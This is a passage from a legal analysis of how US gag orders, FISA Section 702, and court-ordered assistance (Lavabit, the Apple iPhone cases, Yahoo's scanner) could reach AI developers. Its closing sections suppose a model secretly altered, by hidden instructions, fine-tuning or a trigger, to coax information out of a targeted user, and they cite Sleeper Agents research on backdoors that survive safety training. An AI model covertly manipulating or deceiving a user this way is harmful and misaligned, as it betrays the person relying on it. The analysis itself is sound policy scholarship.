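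Outsiders have little chance of checking whether judges apply these rules properly. In a later case before Judge Rogers (2026), the lower court had refused to unseal some of the Justice Department's applications for such gag orders. Law360's *DC Circ. Gag Order Rulings Reveal A Digital Privacy Paradox* predicts that filings linked to grand jury investigations will stay sealed. It advises companies to object when the order arrives, because unsealing the record later is very difficult.

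A user's best protection is often the company's policy. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* says the company notifies users of requests for their data, except in emergencies or when it believes the law forbids this. The report does not say how many requests came with a gag order.

### What the reporting bands reveal

A company under a national security gag can still publish a reporting band, a numerical range that contains the number of demands it has received. The U.S. Code's *Public reporting by persons subject to orders* offers four formats, which cover both national security letters and orders under FISA, the foreign intelligence law.

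| Width of band | What the company counts | Period covered |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (0–999) | NSLs, FISA demands for content and FISA orders for non-content data, each separately | Half a year; FISA figures at least 180 days old |
| 500 (0–499) | The same | The same |
| 250 (0–249) | All national security demands combined | The previous 180 days |
| 100 (0–99) | All national security demands combined | One year, which ended at least a year before publication |

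A company therefore has to choose between detail, precision and speed. In the two widest formats, it must also leave out the first FISA order for a new product until 540 days after receiving the order. Congress apparently did not want a sudden change in the figures to reveal that the government had begun watching a new service.

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* uses the 250 format. For July to December 2025, it lists 0–249 demands affecting 0–249 accounts. OpenAI would have published the same range whether it had received no demands or 249, which is more than the 224 ordinary requests for non-content data it received in those six months.

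Even then, readers could not tell what the government had asked for. Two hundred NSLs would give the FBI some names and addresses, whereas a single Section 702 directive could give the government the conversations of many people. OpenAI's format counts them all together. The number of accounts affected would help, but it is also reported as a range.

Anthropic uses the narrowest band, which has the longest delay, so it cannot publish a figure for 2025 before December 31, 2026. It reported 0–99 demands for 2024 and the same range for 2023, so the true total for the two years could be anything from 0 to 198. A low total seems more likely, since Anthropic received only 22 ordinary requests for content or non-content data as late as the second half of 2025. But counterintelligence agents may be interested in different users than the police are.

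The bands are more informative for companies that receive many demands. AT&T's *Transparency Report*, for example, puts the number of FISA demands for content in the first half of 2025 at 0–499, but the number of customer identifiers they targeted at 15,000–15,999, which shows surveillance on a considerable scale. By contrast, OpenAI's band for late 2025 and Anthropic's for 2023 and 2024 all start at zero.

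A band that starts at zero, such as 0–249, is very weak evidence that a company has received a demand. The law on bands applies to companies under a gag, so a company that has never received a demand seems free to say so. But a cautious lawyer would tell it to publish 0–249 from the start, because a later switch from "none" to a range would reveal the first demand.

### Warrant canaries

Some companies have published warrant canaries, which are regular statements that the company has received no secret demand of a certain kind. If a demand arrives, the company drops the statement and hopes that people notice. The name comes from the canaries that miners took underground, which collapsed when the air turned poisonous.

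Supporters argue that a gag can forbid a company to speak but cannot force it to lie. If a company had to repeat "we have never received a national security letter" after it received one, the government would be compelling false speech, which the First Amendment very rarely allows. But section 2709 forbids a company to disclose the FBI's request "to any person", and does not limit how. A prosecutor could argue that a company that uses a signal it set up in advance has disclosed the request as much as if it had issued a press release.

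No US court has publicly decided whether a company may use a warrant canary to signal that it has received a letter. *Twitter v. Garland* probably helps the government, since a court that lets officials hide whether a company has received zero letters or one may not accept a canary that reveals it. The safest canary for a company is one that lapses unless the company renews it, but that doesn't protect the company if a judge considers the canary's purpose.

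A missing canary is also hard to interpret. Reddit said in its transparency report for 2014 that it had never received an NSL or a FISA order. It left that statement out of the next report, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said only that he had been advised not to comment either way. Many readers reasonably concluded that Reddit had received something, but they could not tell what. In late 2016 Riseup, an email provider popular with activists, failed to update its canary, and some users feared broad surveillance. Riseup later revealed that it had received two sealed FBI warrants in ordinary criminal cases, one about an extortion ring and one about ransomware.

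Companies also remove canaries because a new lawyer dislikes the risk or somebody forgets to update the page. EFF and several partners ran a site called Canary Watch to track these statements, and stopped after about a year, partly because so many changes had no clear meaning. Users learn somewhat more from a canary that is still in place, if they trust the company. But it covers only the demands it names, and a company can't warn its users about covert collection it doesn't know about.

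Neither OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 nor Anthropic's contains a canary. A developer that has already received a demand could not truthfully start one that covers all national security process, but it could still make narrower statements. For years, Cloudflare has listed things it has never done for a government, such as handing over customers' encryption keys. An AI developer could publish a similar statement about model weights, though OpenAI's would need an exception for the copy it delivered to Los Alamos.

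## Does US foreign intelligence law reach AI companies?

The FBI can use a national security letter to get the name behind a chatbot account, but not the conversations. To get those from an American company for intelligence purposes, the government would normally use the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). Congress passed it in 1978, after a Senate committee found that US agencies had spied on people in the United States because of their political views. FISA has two main tracks. Under Title I, a secret court approves each target. Under Section 702, the court approves a set of rules once a year, and the agencies choose foreign targets themselves. Judging by the wording of the law, both probably cover the chats that an AI developer stores, but no FISA order or directive for chatbot conversations is public.

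### Individual orders

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court consists of 11 federal judges and usually hears only the government's side. To get a Title I order, the government must show probable cause that the target is a foreign power or its agent, such as a spy or a member of a terrorist group. It must also show probable cause that the target is using, or about to use, the "facility" the agency wants to watch, such as a phone line or an email account. Title III applies much the same test to physical searches. Both titles cover Americans as well as foreigners.

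An application can fail on the second requirement. In January 2025 the court refused to let the FBI use a classified surveillance technique because the bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the facilities involved. With a chatbot, the obvious facility is one user's account. The FBI could name a suspected spy's Claude account, but it would struggle to justify watching the whole service by arguing that some spies use it.

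The Office of the Director of National Intelligence estimates that individual orders covered 606 targets in 2025, of whom 49 were Americans. The Attorney General can approve some surveillance for up to a year without a court order, but only of channels that only foreign powers use, which excludes a public chatbot.

### Section 702, step by step

Congress added Section 702 in 2008 for foreigners abroad whose messages pass through American companies. The Bush administration had complained that getting an individual order for each of them took too many resources and left a gap in its intelligence, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025). The process has six steps:

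1. **Certification.** Each year the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence tell the court what kinds of intelligence they want. So far the court has approved four: foreign governments, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and, since 2025, drug trafficking. They also submit rules for choosing targets, handling Americans' information and searching the results.
2. **Court approval.** A judge checks the rules against the statute and the Fourth Amendment. In February 2025 the court rejected the first version of the drug certification because the NSA's and CIA's rules on Americans' information were too loose. It approved an amended version in April.
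3. **Directive.** The two officials order a company to help. A directive from 2022, which FISC (2023) quotes in a partly blacked-out opinion, told a company to "immediately provide the Government with all information, facilities, or assistance necessary".
4. **Tasking.** The NSA or the FBI enters a selector, such as an email address or telephone number that the target uses. It must explain in writing why it believes that the user is a foreigner abroad who is likely to have intelligence of an approved kind. Justice Department lawyers review the NSA's choices afterwards.
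5. **Collection.** The company hands over the target's communications, or helps the NSA pick them out of passing traffic.
6. **Searches.** Analysts search what the agencies have collected, sometimes for information about an American.

The government collects communications under Section 702 in two ways. In PRISM collection, it sends selectors, such as email addresses, to a company such as an email provider, which returns the communications from the matching accounts. In upstream collection, telephone and network companies help the NSA find communications to or from a selector as they cross the internet's main cables. PRISM became public in 2013, when the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked slides that named nine participating companies, including Google and Microsoft, which both now run chatbots. The government would have little trouble showing that Section 702 covers Google's email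 service, but whether it has ever asked for Gemini chats is unknown.

PRISM would work better than upstream collection for obtaining AI chats. Chats are normally encrypted between the user's browser and the developer, so the NSA would see only scrambled data on the cable, whereas the developer can supply readable text. The selector would presumably be the email address that the man in Jakarta used to open his account.

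Section 702 seems to rule out reverse searches like the one Homeland Security had OpenAI run, because a selector has to belong to a target the agency has already chosen. Since 2024 the law has also banned "abouts" collection, the collection of messages that only mention a target's selector. If a stranger asks ChatGPT about the man in Jakarta and includes his email address, the agency can't collect that chat just because it contains the address.

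### Targets and searches

ODNI estimates that Section 702 had 349,823 targets in 2025, up from 291,824 in 2024 and 268,590 in 2023. It counts each selector as a separate target unless it knows that several belong to the same person, so the number of people is probably lower. ODNI doesn't break the figures down by company or type of service, so they don't show whether AI chats contributed to the increase.

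The most heated dispute over Section 702 is about searches for Americans' messages. When an agency collects a foreigner's email, it also gets the messages of any American who wrote to him, and it can later search for that American by name without a warrant. The FBI used 57,094 search terms about Americans in the year to November 2023, 5,518 the next year and 7,413 the year after. The drop followed a 2024 law that requires a supervisor or lawyer to approve each search in advance and bans most searches meant only to find evidence of a crime. The FBI can search the data of only about 3% of targets, those relevant to its own open investigations. The CIA, the NSA and the National Counterterrorism Center together reported another 7,724 search terms about Americans for 2025.

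Collecting AI chats might sweep in fewer Americans than collecting email does, because usually only one party to a chat is human. But a foreign user may paste in an American colleague's messages or let an agent read a shared inbox. Business accounts could be a larger source of Americans' data. If a foreign company builds an app on an American model, the prompts of all its users, including any in the United States, may reach the developer through one account. Under a directive aimed at that company, the government could then collect the chats of people no agency had targeted.

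Users would rarely learn of any of this. The government must notify defendants if it plans to use FISA evidence against them. It did so in 12 criminal proceedings from 2023 to 2025, and none of those notices involved Section 702.

### Who counts as a provider?

The statute, as published by GovInfo, lists the kinds of "electronic communication service provider" that a Section 702 directive can bind:

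- (A) a telecommunications carrier
- (B) a provider of electronic communication service
- (C) a provider of a remote computing service
- (D) any other communication service provider that has access to communications as it transmits or stores them
- (E) any other company that offers a service and can get at equipment that "is being or may be used" to carry or hold communications

A final clause also covers the officers, employees, custodians and agents of any of these entities. As worded, it would allow the government to address a directive to an engineer instead of the company.

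(E), which Congress added in 2024, is broader than (D) because the service no longer has to be a communication service, and the company needs access only to the equipment, not to the messages. The older list was already broad. In testimony published by Alston & Bird, the privacy scholar Peter Swire argued that a court ruling against Section 702 would affect almost any company that operates in both the European Union and the United States.

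**A chatbot company** probably fits (B) or (C). FISA takes both definitions from the laws that govern ordinary warrants and wiretaps, so the dispute over whether the Stored Communications Act covers AI chats also affects whether FISA reaches the developer. Covering the developer protects users under the Stored Communications Act but exposes them to collection without a warrant under FISA.

A developer that trains models on its users' chats might fall outside the Stored Communications Act's rules on remote computing, because of the Act's limit on how the company uses the data. FISA leaves out that limit and borrows only the definition of the service, which is public storage or processing of data over a communications network. The developer's users could therefore lose the Act's protection while the developer still had to obey a FISA directive. If neither (B) nor (C) covered the developer,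 the government could rely on (E), since the developer has access to the servers that store the chats. The developer's remaining argument would be that a message to a machine is not a communication at all, which US courts have long rejected for other websites.

**A cloud host**, such as Amazon or Microsoft, rents out the computers on which many developers run their models. It is a textbook remote computing service, so (C) clearly covers it. A directive to the host might let an agency get a developer's data without the developer finding out. But the host may hold that data only in encrypted form, or be unable to tell which records belong to one user. A host that also sells the model through its own cloud, as Amazon does with Claude, would be more useful to the agency because it might handle the prompts itself.

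**A data-centre landlord** supplies the building, power and cooling, and may never see a message. The 2022 directive led to a closely related case, in which the company that received it, whose name is still secret, argued that it was not a provider under the law as it then stood. The court agreed, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court of Review upheld the ruling on appeal in 2023. *The New York Times* later reported that the dispute concerned a data centre for cloud computing. Congress responded to the ruling with clause (E).

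The clause excludes dwellings, hotels and similar public accommodation, community facilities and restaurants, but not data centres. A landlord whose technicians hold keys to the server cages seems to be covered. An investment fund that only owns the building could argue that it neither provides a service nor has access to the equipment. Either might be able only to let agents into the room, and the data there could be encrypted. FISA mentioned landlords before 2024. Its section on immunity from lawsuits, in a 2021 text published by Justia, included "a landlord, custodian, or other person" whom the government could require to help.

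The Justice Department told senators in April 2024 that it would use (E) only for the type of company involved in the 2022 case. If it keeps that promise, it will have to rely on (B), (C) or (D) to reach a chatbot company. But the promise isn't in the statute, and outsiders can't check whether the department is keeping it, because the government issues directives in secret.

### The lapse of June 2026

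Section 702 has never been permanent. Congress renewed it for two years in April 2024, then passed two short extensions in spring 2026 while members argued about whether to require warrants for searches. A compromise looked possible until President Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official known for attacking the president's opponents, as acting Director of National Intelligence. Democrats who usually support the programme refused to renew it under him, according to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026). All of Title VII, the part of FISA that contains Section 702, expired on June 12, 2026.

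Collection has continued anyway because the law that created Section 702 keeps any "order, authorization, or directive" already issued in effect until its own expiry date. The court approved the latest certifications on March 17, 2026, so collection can run until March 2027, according to the Brennan Center's *Section 702 Surveillance Will Continue Until March 2027* (2026). As of early December, the court's order was still secret.

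The law is less certain for an AI developer that had received no directive by June 12. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains that Title VII still applies to authorisations that remain in effect. The government could therefore argue that it may issue new directives under the March certifications. The developer could reply that Congress preserved only existing directives. No court has publicly decided the question, which would matter most to young companies because they are the least likely to have received a directive before the lapse.

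### Could a company now refuse?

Some commentators have suggested that companies already under directives might stop complying, either because they think the duty has ended or because they fear lawsuits from customers. A 2008 dispute involving Yahoo suggests that courts would still enforce the directives. Yahoo had refused to obey directives under the Protect America Act, a temporary law that preceded Section 702. That law expired in February 2008, while the case was pending. The court held that it could still enforce directives issued before the expiry, and it ordered Yahoo to comply. The Court of Review upheld the order that August without discussing the effect of the lapse.

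The government had threatened Yahoo with a fine of $250,000 a day and asked for it to double each week. At that rate, it would have reached $256 million a day by the eleventh week. Without the doubling, the fine would have come to about $91 million a year, which OpenAI or Google could easily pay for a while.

A company making the same argument today would have a weaker case than Yahoo did, because Congress has since strengthened the transition clause. The Brennan Center points out that the clause also preserves companies' immunity from lawsuits for obeying an existing directive. *Congress Again Approaches Deadline for Extending FISA 702 Authorities*, written by the law firm Wiley before the lapse, refers to a lack of good-faith protection for companies that respond to FISA directives. The Congressional Research Service reads the clause as the Brennan Center does and quotes the clause's language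 on liability, so its account is more convincing than Wiley's.

Lawyers on opposite sides of the surveillance debate also expect any refusal to fail. Glenn Gerstell, a former general counsel of the NSA, told NPR that the lapse was clearly not "a horrific risk", though he thought Congress was irresponsible to accept any risk. Elizabeth Goitein of the Brennan Center, who wants the law reformed, said the court has 30 days to resolve such a challenge and would probably need less.

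An AI company would do better to argue that it is not a provider, as the unnamed company did successfully in 2022. It could file that challenge with the court even if the statute had lapsed. The public might not hear about the case for years. Yahoo's name stayed secret until 2013, so an AI developer could already have lost a similar case without the public knowing.

### Renewal and the defence bill

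In November 2026 the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the head of the CIA asked Congress to restore Section 702. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill before the newly elected Congress takes office in January. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act before then. He warned that a renewal next year would produce "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*). Senator Ron Wyden opposed renewal without major reforms, and told Sledge (2026, *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*) that he had never felt so close to getting them. Demand Progress and 26 other groups signed a letter against using the defence bill to restore Section 702 (Demand Progress, 2026, *Privacy Advocates to Congress*).

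As of November 18, House and Senate negotiators had not decided whether the bill would include Section 702. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article published on December 4, reported no later decision.

The warrant requirement that reformers want would apply only to searches for Americans, so it would not protect the man in Jakarta. The definition of a provider may matter more for AI companies. One Senate bill, S. 3893, would narrow that definition and require warrants, while a House bill, H.R. 8035, would extend the law unchanged.

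If Congress does nothing by March 2027, the government will need a Title I order for each target whose communications it wants to collect inside the United States. It could not replace the whole programme that way, because Section 702 had nearly 600 times as many targets in 2025 as the individual orders did, and many of them might not meet the Title I test. Section 702 requires only that a foreigner abroad is likely to have useful intelligence, so an engineer who knows about a weapons programme could qualify without being an agent of a foreign power. In June two Republican committee chairs asked Secretary of State Marco Rubio to have an executive order drafted, if necessary, to fill the gap. Such an order could expand collection outside FISA, but it could not extend the statute.

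### Why FISA is a poor route to model weights

A directive can demand "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" to collect foreign intelligence from a particular target's communications. Although that wording sounds broad enough to include a model, a developer's own weights are not anyone's communications. The immunity section's definition of assistance, also published by GovInfo, includes access to "facilities, or another form of assistance", so a company may have to do more than copy files. Yahoo's 2015 scanning of its customers' incoming email drew attention to the separate question of how much engineering the government can demand.

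The government would have a stronger argument for obtaining a custom model. If a foreign ministry fine-tuned a model on its own documents through an American developer's service, the US government could argue that the resulting weights are data the developer stores for a surveillance target, much like a file in a cloud account. No such case is public, but if a court accepted that argument, an intelligence agency might get the ministry's version, and perhaps the underlying model with it.

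Title III would help the government obtain the weights only if a foreign agent already had them. If a spy had stolen a model and kept it on a rented server in Virginia, the FBI could ask the court for permission to search the server. It could not search the developer's offices on that basis unless it had probable cause to believe that a foreign power or its agent was using them.

Title V of FISA, the business-records power, once looked like the most promising of the law's titles for obtaining weights. After the September 11 attacks, Congress let the FBI use it to seek "any tangible thing" relevant to a foreign intelligence or terrorism investigation. The government might have argued that a drive containing a model's weights was such a thing, but it would still have had to explain why an investigation needed the whole model.

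That version largely expired on March 15, 2020. It still applies only to investigations that had begun before that date and to offences that began or occurred before it, and few of those cases are likely to require a copy of a current model. In newer investigations, the FBI can seek records only from common carriers (such as airlines), hotels and similar accommodation, physical storage facilities, and vehicle rental companies. It must also give specific facts suggesting that the person the records concern is a foreign power or its agent. An AI developer is none of these businesses, and its weights are not records about a foreign agent. The FBI might call a data centre a physical storage facility, but it would still have to give facts linking the records to a foreign power or its agent. ODNI counted three business-records orders in 2025, and has identified none under the narrower rules since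 2023.

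## Can a court make a company hand over its keys or write new code?

US surveillance laws often require a company to give "assistance", but courts have not settled how much. The two best-known disputes, over the email company Lavabit in 2013 and Apple in 2016, ended without resolving this. No court is publicly known to have ordered an AI developer to surrender an encryption key or write surveillance software, so AI developers' duties have to be inferred from cases about email, telephones and phone locks.

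### Lavabit

Lavabit was a small email company with about 400,000 users, run by its sole manager, Ladar Levison. In 2013 the FBI wanted information about one of its users. The published court papers don't name the user, but The Register (2013) identified him as Edward Snowden. Judge Agee (2014) described what happened next in *In re: Under Seal*, the decision on Lavabit's appeal.

On June 28 a magistrate judge authorised a pen/trap device, which records when an account sends and receives messages and with whom, but not what they say. The order required Lavabit to provide all the "technical assistance necessary" to install and use it. Levison told agents the same day that the user had turned on encryption. He led them to believe he could get around it, but said he did not want to "defeat" his own system. The judge promptly issued a second order, for unencrypted data.

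For the next eleven days, Levison ignored the FBI's requests to talk. On July 13 he offered to collect the login times, internet addresses and message headers himself for $2,000. He would deliver them after 60 days, or whenever his schedule allowed. Daily updates would cost another $1,500. The government refused because it wanted the data in real time and could not check what he gave it.

Three days later the government obtained a warrant for Lavabit's private encryption keys. Levison, who came to court without a lawyer, agreed to let the FBI install its device but objected that handing over the keys would compromise all his users' traffic. The FBI installed the device, but the data it collected was encrypted, so it could not tell the target's messages from anyone else's. On August 1 Judge Claude Hilton ordered Lavabit to hand over the keys by 5 p.m. the next day. He accepted that the keys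 would let the government read every user's mail, but thought it reasonable to expect that the government would not do so.

Just before the deadline, Levison gave the FBI the keys on paper. In a motion quoted by Motherboard, prosecutors complained that the printout was 11 largely illegible pages in what looked like 4-point type. On August 5 Hilton fined Levison $5,000 a day until he produced a usable electronic copy. Two days later, after the FBI had lost six weeks of data, Levison gave in and shut the company down, writing that he would not "become complicit in crimes against the American people".

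The Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and neighbouring states, upheld the contempt ruling in April 2014. Lavabit argued on appeal that the pen/trap law required it only to help attach the device, not to make the data readable, but it had never made that argument to Hilton. Agee wrote that Levison's one-sentence objection in July was a "vague statement of personal preference". A party that first raises an argument on appeal must at least show that the lower court made a plain error, and Lavabit had not tried to.

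Hilton had relied on both the pen/trap order and the warrant, so the appeals court needed to uphold only one of them. It therefore never considered the objection in Lavabit's reply brief that the warrant allowed "general rummaging" through other customers' mail. Whether a court can compel a company to produce a master key is still open. The wording of the pen/trap law gives both sides a little support. Its clause on outgoing messages requires help with "installation", while the clause on incoming ones adds "operation", which could include decryption.

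The Justice Department has still cited the Lavabit case in arguing against Apple, accurately describing it as one that upheld sanctions for withholding a key. Another company could reply that the penalty stood because of Lavabit's mistakes in court. Its position would also be stronger if it had promptly offered the data for the one account at issue, because the government would then find it harder to argue that it needed the key.

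### How one key exposed every user

Lavabit had five pairs of keys, one for each method of connecting to its mail service, and used the same pairs for all its customers. Anyone could use the public key in a pair to encrypt a message to Lavabit, and the private key decrypted it. In a common form of web encryption at the time, the user's computer chose a secret number, encrypted it with the public key and sent it to the company. Both sides then used that number to protect the rest of the session. Someone who recorded the traffic and later got the private key could decrypt the number, and then the whole session. Dan Auerbach, an EFF technologist, said that Facebook's private key would have given its holder access to the personal information of a fifth of the world's population.

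Forward secrecy greatly reduces this danger. The two computers exchange temporary values to create a new key for each session, then delete the key. An eavesdropper cannot work out the key from those values. The company's long-term key only proves that the server is genuine, so a government that obtains it cannot decrypt old recordings. TLS 1.3, the 2018 version of the standard that protects web traffic, made forward secrecy the norm. A government with the long-term key can still pose as the company and intercept new connections, but it must do so while the user is online and risks leaving traces.

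Forward secrecy protects AI chats only on their way to the developer. The developer can normally read the chats it stores, and so could an agency with the storage keys and a copy of the database. But an agency with a warrant for one account does not need a key, because the developer can decrypt that account's chats and hand them over. The agency is more likely to demand keys if the developer refuses, or if it does not trust the developer to comply.

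### The All Writs Act and two iPhones

If no specific statute covers the help investigators want, they can turn to the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to do their work, provided these are "agreeable to the usages and principles of law". In *United States v. New York Telephone* (1977), the Supreme Court relied on it to make a telephone company help the FBI install a pen register. Judges since then have weighed how closely the company is connected to the matter, how heavy the burden is, and whether the government needs the help.

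On February 16, 2016, Magistrate Judge Sheri Pym used the Act in a terrorism case. Syed Rizwan Farook, one of the attackers who had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, left behind a locked iPhone. The *Order Compelling Apple, Inc. to Assist Agents in Search* required Apple to do three things:

- disable the feature that could erase the phone after too many wrong passcodes
- let the FBI enter passcodes electronically instead of by hand
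- remove the software's delays between guesses

Apple would have had to write new software and sign it, because an iPhone runs only software that Apple has signed. The software would contain the phone's unique identifier so that it worked only on that phone. Apple could keep the phone on its own premises and let the FBI send passcode guesses remotely. Apple had five business days to object that the burden was unreasonable, and it did.

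Two weeks later, in a drug case in Brooklyn, a different magistrate judge refused the government's request to make Apple unlock an iPhone 5s. The phone ran an older operating system, so Apple could unlock it without writing new software, and it had complied with such orders at least 70 times. Orenstein (2016) nevertheless ruled in *In re Order Requiring Apple, Inc* that the Act did not authorise the order, mainly because Congress had considered giving the government this power and had not done so.

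He pointed to the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to build their networks so that the government can tap them. It exempts "information services", a class that he thought included Apple and probably includes chatbots. Unlike the law behind Britain's technical capability notices, it also gives agencies no authority to dictate a product's design. The government replied that a court could order whatever Congress had not prohibited. Orenstein answered that this view would let a judge grant a power that every member of Congress had just voted against.

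No appeals court ruled on either dispute. The FBI got into Farook's phone with outside help, and Pym (2016) cancelled her order on March 29 in *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order*. In Brooklyn someone supplied the passcode, and the case ended as moot in April, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A magistrate judge's opinion does not bind other courts, so an AI developer could cite Orenstein's opinion, but other judges would be free to reject it.

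### Undue burden

Apple estimated that the San Bernardino software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. In its *Government's Reply in Support of Motion to Compel* (2016), the Justice Department called this trivial for a company with more than 100,000 employees, and offered to pay. It also had a precedent in *Mountain Bell* (1980), where the Ninth Circuit upheld an order making a telephone company program twelve computers to trace calls, despite the company's complaint that the work tied up key staff and risked malfunctions. That ruling binds federal courts in California, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could win there just by arguing that the All Writs Act never covers programming.

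But Mountain Bell was programming its own network to trace calls, while Apple would have been making a tool to defeat a security feature it sold to customers. Orenstein thought this difference mattered. The company in *New York Telephone* was a regulated utility with a duty to serve the public, and it already used pen registers for its own purposes. He described the San Bernardino order as requiring a "brand new product" that made Apple's existing products less useful.

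He also counted burdens other than money. At the hearing he asked whether a court could force a drug company to supply lethal injections if it objected to the death penalty. The government had no ready answer, and later wrote only that it would depend on the facts. The question exposes a weakness in the government's position, because a test based only on staff time and cost would allow almost any order against a rich company.

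The Justice Department also wanted judges to consider only the order in front of them, while Orenstein took account of the dozen similar cases then pending. His approach would help an AI developer more as requests increase, because a tool built for one user could be reused for hundreds.

### Compelled speech

Apple also argued that computer code is speech, so an order to write code compels a company to speak. The order would then have to pass strict scrutiny, as gag orders on national security letters must. The Justice Department replied that the law often makes people say things they would rather not, such as when a witness must testify. It argued that the order concerned what the software did, left Apple free to write it in any way that worked, and did not require Apple to address anyone, since the code would never leave the company.

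This reply is fairly persuasive for code that nobody else will read, but less so for the signature, because Apple vouches for software by signing it. Neither magistrate judge decided the question. Lu (2025) applies the compelled-speech argument to AI in *Compute Monitoring*, which concerns proposals to make cloud companies report on customers who train large models. She contends that forcing those companies to build decryption tools would probably be compelled speech, but no court is publicly known to have ruled on such a requirement.

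### Assistance clauses and Yahoo's scanner

For live surveillance, the government usually does not need the All Writs Act, because the Wiretap Act and FISA contain assistance clauses much like the one in Lavabit's order. These clauses require a company to help "unobtrusively" and with "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service.

An order can fail if it conflicts with the Wiretap Act's requirement that interception cause "a minimum of interference" with the customer's service. In *Company v. United States* (2003), the FBI wanted to listen to people in a car through the car's built-in emergency call system. The Ninth Circuit agreed that the Act could apply to the company that ran the system, but ruled against the FBI because the customer could not use the emergency service while agents were listening.

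In October 2016 Reuters reported that Yahoo had secretly built software the year before to search all its users' incoming email for the NSA or the FBI. The classified demand covered hundreds of millions of accounts, according to Fortune's *Yahoo Has Reportedly Been Spying on Hundreds of Millions* (2016), which carried the story. *The New York Times* then gave a different account, summarised by Stanford Law School. The newspaper's sources said that a judge of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court had issued an individual order, and that Yahoo had adapted its existing system for finding spam and child sexual abuse material to look for a digital "signature" used by a state-sponsored terrorist group. CBS News reported that Yahoo kept copies of matching emails for the FBI.

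The sources also disagreed about the law. The officials who spoke to Reuters cited Section 702, as the ABA Journal noted, while those who spoke to the *Times* described an order based on probable cause. Yahoo called the Reuters story misleading and said that the scanning "does not exist on our systems", in a statement quoted by IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. That statement could be true even if Yahoo had used the scanner and later removed it. Reuters' sources said the scanner ran only briefly in spring 2015, until Yahoo's security team discovered it. The team's head, Alex Stamos, left that June over the decision to comply, according to infoDOCKET's *Yahoo Secretly Scanned Customer Emails for U.S. Intelligence* (2016).

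If the *Times* was right, the court stretched FISA's rule that an individual order must concern a "facility" the target uses. A facility is normally an account or a phone line, but here it was apparently a pattern that could appear in anyone's mail. Robert Litt, then the intelligence agencies' top lawyer, argued in Fortune that a computer's scan, like a virus scan, should not count as a search requiring a warrant, though a virus scan protects users and does not save their mail for the FBI.

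### Demands for source code

The government might prefer to write the software itself. In a footnote to its brief against Apple, the Justice Department wrote that it had not demanded the iPhone's source code and Apple's signing key because it thought Apple would find that "less palatable". It then suggested that Apple might prefer handing them over, since its programmers would have less work, and cited the Lavabit ruling. In the same brief, it called the code and the signing key "the keys to the kingdom".

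In March 2016 the news site ZDNet reported that the government had already demanded source code from other technology companies, in sealed civil cases and before the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, to look for flaws it could exploit. Its unnamed source said the companies usually lost. A Justice Department spokesperson acknowledged past demands for source code and private keys but gave no details. None of the rulings is public, so outsiders cannot tell what law the courts relied on.

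### What could a court make an AI developer build?

**Logging one user's chats** would be the easiest order to defend. If a customer has chosen a setting under which the developer keeps no chats, the government could use a wiretap order to ask the developer to start copying that account's conversations. Like ordinary telephone surveillance, this needs little work and does not disrupt the service. A court has already made an AI developer keep data it would have deleted, though in a civil case. In May 2025 a magistrate judge hearing *The New York Times*'s copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations, including ones that users had deleted. The duty to keep new chats ended that September.

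Searching everyone's chats for a phrase or a piece of code would resemble Yahoo's scanner. Developers already run automatic checks for misuse, so the extra work might be small. The main objection would be that the company is searching millions of people's chats to find a few.

**Signing a special build** of an app, for instance one that secretly copies files from the target's laptop, is closest to the San Bernardino order, but two important differences favour the developer. First, Farook was dead and his employer, which owned the phone, had agreed to the search, whereas this target would be using his own device and trusting the update. Second, the FBI already had Farook's phone, whereas the special build would use the company's update system to break in. Users who heard of this might stop installing security updates. The developer of a chatbot on a website might not need to sign anything,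 because its server sends the page's code to the browser and can send one user a different version.

**Changing how the model behaves** has no close precedent. A developer could do it in at least three ways:

1. It could add hidden instructions to one account, such as telling the model to ask where the user is staying. This takes minutes.
2. It could fine-tune a separate copy of the model and send only the target's messages to it. The work might be comparable to what Apple faced.
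3. It could train the model that everyone uses to act differently when it encounters a certain name or phrase. As with Lavabit's key, every user would bear a risk so that the government could reach one.

The assistance clauses fit all three badly because they concern the collection of communications. A model that coaxes information out of someone is more like an undercover agent than a wiretap. If the model also gave that person worse answers, the developer could cite the 2003 car ruling on interference. The government would probably have to rely on the All Writs Act and argue that the altered model was necessary to carry out a warrant. A court that accepted the government's reading of the Act could agree because no statute forbids such an order. The developer could use Orenstein's reading to argue that such a far-reaching power must come from Congress.

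An AI developer's compelled-speech argument would also be stronger than Apple's. The Justice Department relied on the fact that nobody outside Apple would see the code, but an altered model would address the target in words the government had shaped. The argument's weakness is that a model's answers may not count as the developer's speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI, that its chatbot's answers were speech.

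### Why the target would probably not notice

A user of a hosted chatbot sees only its answers. He cannot inspect the weights or hidden instructions, and has no official copy of either for comparison. The same question often gets different answers because the software chooses words partly at random, and developers update their models frequently. A suspicious user could ask the model the same questions many times from his own account and a friend's. That might reveal a crude change, but not one that appears only when he mentions a particular person.

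Even experts who have a model's weights could miss a hidden trigger. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training, and training on prompts designed to provoke the behaviour could teach a model to hide it better. Anthropic researchers later detected such models by examining their internal activity, which users of a hosted service cannot see.

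The developer's own staff would have a better chance of noticing, as Yahoo's security team did. They might find an unexplained copy of the model, or an account whose messages went to the wrong server. If they asked about it, managers could bring them under the same gag order, which would bar them from warning the user.

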